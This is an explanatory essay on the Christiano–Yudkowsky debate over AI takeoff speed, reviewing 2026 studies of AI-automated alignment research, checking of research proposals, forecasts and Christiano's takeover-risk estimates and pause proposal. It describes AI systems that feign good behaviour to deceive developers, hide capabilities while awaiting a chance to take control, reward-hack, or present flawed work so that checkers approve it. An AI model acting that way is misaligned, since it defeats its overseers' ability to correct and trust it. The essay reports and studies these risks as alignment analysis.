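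Finally, people have to be able to tell whether the AI's work is good. Yudkowsky doubted that they could. Christiano replied that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field of research and development.

| Premise | Does it need smooth growth in capability? | Does it need calendar time? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems resemble later ones | Yes | No |
| Researchers can study their failures | Yes | Yes, to run experiments and act on the results |
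| AI can help alignment research before it doubles the pace of AI research | Yes | Yes, to make use of the help |
| Checking work is easier than producing it | No | Only as long as the checking takes |

AI can make up for some of the missing time by working faster, but only on the tasks it can take over. Suppose it speeds up research fourfold, so that two years of progress in capability takes six months. If alignment research sped up equally, it would also make two years of progress in those six months. But if people still do a quarter of alignment research, such as checks, at their old pace, it speeds up only about 2.3 times and makes about 14 months of progress. Smooth progress alone therefore doesn't ensure that alignment research keeps up. Christiano himself saw a real chance that it would take only months for AI to go from having large effects on the world to making it unrecognisable.

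### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main objection to learning as you go is that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time people face a system so powerful that a failure would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Christiano agreed, but he rejected the further claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments before that point. Researchers could already practise on small models of alignment failures, tests of how well they understood a network's inner workings, and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer.

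Yudkowsky can reply that the most important failure may not show up in practice. An AI that understands its situation might behave well to deceive its developers, hiding every other fault. Christiano thought researchers could study this kind of deception in advance too. Nothing else they learn will be enough unless they solve it, but once they do, they can go on to study the remaining problems. One commenter on the post added that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some early attempts to learn from.

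Christiano also argued that if developers keep selecting systems that achieve impressive things during training, an AI that hides what it can do will lose out to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to expect early signs of capability, but a weaker reason to expect early signs of bad intentions, because an AI can do excellent work while waiting for a chance to take control.

People usually settle technical disagreements by seeing what works. Christiano conceded that this may not happen with alignment, because developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving it and may not find out that they needed to until it is too late. He thought this made alignment a much harder problem for institutions, but not a much harder scientific problem. The commenter who expected clumsy early attempts at deception was again more hopeful, arguing that many products will need some alignment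 to sell, since nobody can deploy a power grid controller that keeps doing unsafe things. That is true of visible faults, but the failures Christiano described in 2019 would leave customers satisfied for years.

### Whether AI can do alignment research

By 2026, researchers could test some of these premises directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and shared the results.

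The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaves honestly in 50% of cases and training raises this to 91%, the training has closed 82% of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. All ten also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

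Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. The result more fairly shows that AI can try far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the researchers' $150.

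In a smaller experiment in the same study, a weaker system helped align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on one index of capability, had about 60 hours to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on automated audits of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had nine agents research how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

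These results support the premise that AI can help with alignment, at least where a computer can score the outcome. They don't show that this help will come before AI speeds up the rest of AI research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in general AI research. The models chose the experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So AI is already good at capability research too. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will fall behind, because serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get. A half-hour training run can't reveal such failures, and finding them takes calendar time that a fast takeoff wouldn't leave.

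### Whether anyone can check it

A computer did the checking in those experiments, but much of alignment research can't be scored automatically, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models make that judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and recruited ten researchers to grade them from 1 to 5. Four researchers graded each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and graded one proposal at least two points above the other.

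Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, so almost none of the models did detectably better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when grading them one at a time.

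The human results are more troubling for Christiano's premise. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time about which proposal was better. An AI could write proposals faster than experienced people could agree on their merits. But judging proposals is a hard kind of checking, because it means predicting which research will be useful before anyone has done it. The premise is more plausible for finished work, where a checker can examine results. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether they were right.

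Models do better when they have a definite error to find. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with one flaw added. A model had to pick the sound version when shown the pair in both orders, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Its true ability may be a little higher, because a human review suggested that about 14% of the pairs were faulty. But the models tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A human or AI researcher who wanted to get bad work past them could present it that way.

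When proposing new methods takes little effort, checkers also need to be more accurate. Suppose one in ten of an AI's proposed methods is sound, and a checker judges each one correctly 77% of the time. Out of 100 methods, the checker approves about 8 of the 10 sound ones and about 21 of the 90 unsound ones, so nearly three-quarters of the approved methods are unsound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that mistakes of this kind could lead researchers to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage their work.

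Christiano himself had raised a related difficulty in 2022, when he wrote that an AI that learns from human judgements will eventually learn the errors in them too. Better scores would help, but people still have to decide what to score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the forum writer frmsaul proposes leaving the measurable tasks to AI so that people can concentrate on the rest. The rest includes questions that frmsaul finds hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

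## How the forecast stands in December 2026 and what Christiano says now

In September 2021, Christiano gave Yudkowsky several forecasts about the years before superintelligence, some of which can now be checked. The two struggled to find predictions they disagreed on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", which left little to bet on.

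### The forecasts of 2021

OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable when it appeared. Christiano called it almost useless and expected it to become steadily more useful with each year of research. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, it would have been worth at most $160 million a year after four years. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool Claude Code alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after general release. Coding assistants did improve through many slightly better models, as Christiano had said, but income from them grew much faster than he had guessed. Yudkowsky had been ready to bet on "literally anything else" than that curve,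 but he had also said that neither five years of stagnation nor mass adoption within two years would surprise him much, so he can't claim much credit.

Christiano estimated spending at roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to be something more like trillions by the time AI was automating AI research, driven mostly by the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, so investment is moving in the direction Christiano predicted. He also thought revenues would probably reach the trillions. The leading developers' sales are still in the billions, and in November 2026 Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing when AI progress had sped up.

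Christiano wrongly expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He thought Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost and that competitors would erode that markup. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. This matters a little for takeoff, because Christiano's case relies on competition to keep any one developer from getting far ahead, and Nvidia kept a large lead in a lucrative market.

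Christiano thought it "very likely" that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe. Growth hasn't reached that rate yet, though he also said it might do so too late to be much use as a warning.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did put odds on one disagreement, about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

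They scored the bet by comparing the probabilities each had assigned to the outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved all but the hardest of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. A commenter under Christiano's post reports that the prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and that Christiano confirmed this.

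Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also written that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer. The result also involved some luck, since Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already solve (*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, 2025). A long comment on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, evidently by Christiano, gives a more useful measure of his error. It puts public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. That suggests he had misjudged how fast AI would improve, which is a different mistake from misjudging how smoothly it would improve.

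### Economic growth so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised estimate that Axios reported in November. That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output takes more than 16 years to double. World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years.

Some of the American growth came from companies building data centres, which counts as output whether or not the AI inside them later proves useful. Workers producing more per hour would be a better sign that AI is useful. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

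Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its trend until superintelligence arrived, and so far it has. This would fit Christiano's forecast equally well if superintelligence were 15 years away, since the years of rapid growth he predicted could still come first. It is harder to reconcile with his forecast only if superintelligence is close.

### How fast AI is improving

The best evidence that it may be close comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

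Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

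If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI has made progress there about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the first of the successive doublings Christiano predicted for AI research, although at only one company. Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. The best-supported part of Christiano's forecast is now the gradual automation he described before AI does all of the research.

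However, people may not recognise such changes promptly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

In its other assessment, from 20 November, METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software work, and their length is the time they take skilled people. Models could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that the length models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. If AI's economic output grew that fast as it overtook human output, the takeoff would be fast by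 Christiano's definition. But a model that can attempt tasks ten times as long does not necessarily produce ten times as much, especially if it fails half the time.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects all this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time for a four-year doubling. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

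### What Christiano expects now

Christiano's view is closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's. In his September statement, he wrote that AI could take anywhere from several months to several years to become capable of doing all AI research. He thought the resulting recursive self-improvement might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he called the evidence very uncertain.

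If it is, the first six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the roughly nine years since the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average pace over those years. Christiano believed this progress would produce superintelligence, and that without more robust alignment people would permanently lose control of it.

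Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This may be a smaller change than it seems, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions, and he gives superintelligence about a one in three chance in that scenario. If AI can take over only if it is superintelligent, these figures imply that he thinks a takeover is at least 30% likely if superintelligence arrives.

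Between those two statements, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His 15% estimate in September covered the same period but allowed that companies or governments might slow development.

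Much of Christiano's alarm comes from mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, as well as to METR's findings. In his second lecture, he argued that the advances of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but said it also attracts much more attention and investment. The comparison is worrying but imperfect, because a computer can often check a proof with little computation, whereas an idea for training AI may need an expensive experiment.

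Progress in mathematics also counts against his 2021 expectation that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In about 15 months, AI went from narrowly earning a gold medal in a contest for school students to outpacing a decade of professional research.

Christiano now sees little chance that the world will make the transition "in a way that looks smooth" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is compatible with his 2018 argument, since progress without jumps can still be too fast for institutions to keep up.

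### Why he wants developers to pause

Christiano thinks AI developers should stop improving their algorithms for now, both for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for the reinforcement learning that follows. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

His main reason is that poor security could make it impossible to slow down later. A company might build a dangerously capable model and want to spend six months making it safe. If a rival has already stolen the model or the methods behind it, the rival can keep going, and the company will feel pressure to do the same. Each algorithmic advance that a company can't protect makes a later slowdown harder. In his introduction to the interview, Patel names China as the likely thief.

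According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thought fixing security would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. That could take up much of the year in which he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence, so he wants the pause to start immediately. He admitted that few people share this view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

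The argument is convincing for methods that a thief could easily copy, but less so for methods that other developers would soon discover themselves, because a pause at two companies would not stop those developers.

A pause would also leave more time for alignment. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that correcting reward hacking and building better graders, the systems that score a model's work in training, will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds. For example, if two approaches each had a 40% chance of working and were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one works. The current approaches probably aren't independent, though, because an AI that deceives its overseers might defeat them all.

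The remaining hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. This is still the 2022 plan, in which AI helps align its successors, but people would have far less time to judge whether the help was any good. Scott reports that in October Christiano predicted much of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI.

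### The 2018 definition if superintelligence comes by late 2027

If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, it would almost certainly come before world output had doubled within any four-year period. This is an inference from Christiano's forecast and his definition of slow takeoff. If output grew by 3% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027 to double in four years.

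In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano evidently offered a growth bet that allowed for this possibility. He gave a 25% chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by only 46%. Yudkowsky would win the bet if it became clear that AI research by AI would lead to a singularity before there was time for rapid growth. Christiano now thinks that, if nobody slows down, there is roughly a one in three chance of something very like that happening within a year.

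The takeoff could still be slow by his definition. Even a superintelligent AI would need time to build factories, power stations and robots, so world output might not double in a single year until several years after the AI arrived. In the following examples, superintelligence arrives in late 2027, and output grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027.

| Growth of world output from 2028 | Growth over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
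|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 100% | 52% | Fast |
| 10%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 112% | Slow |
| 10%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 100% | 185% | Slow |

All three cases would count as fast if AI took over before output had doubled over four years. Without a takeover, one extra year of construction changes the label from fast to slow. But nearly all the extraordinary growth in the two slow cases comes after superintelligence, so people can't learn from it while the most capable systems are still weak enough to correct.
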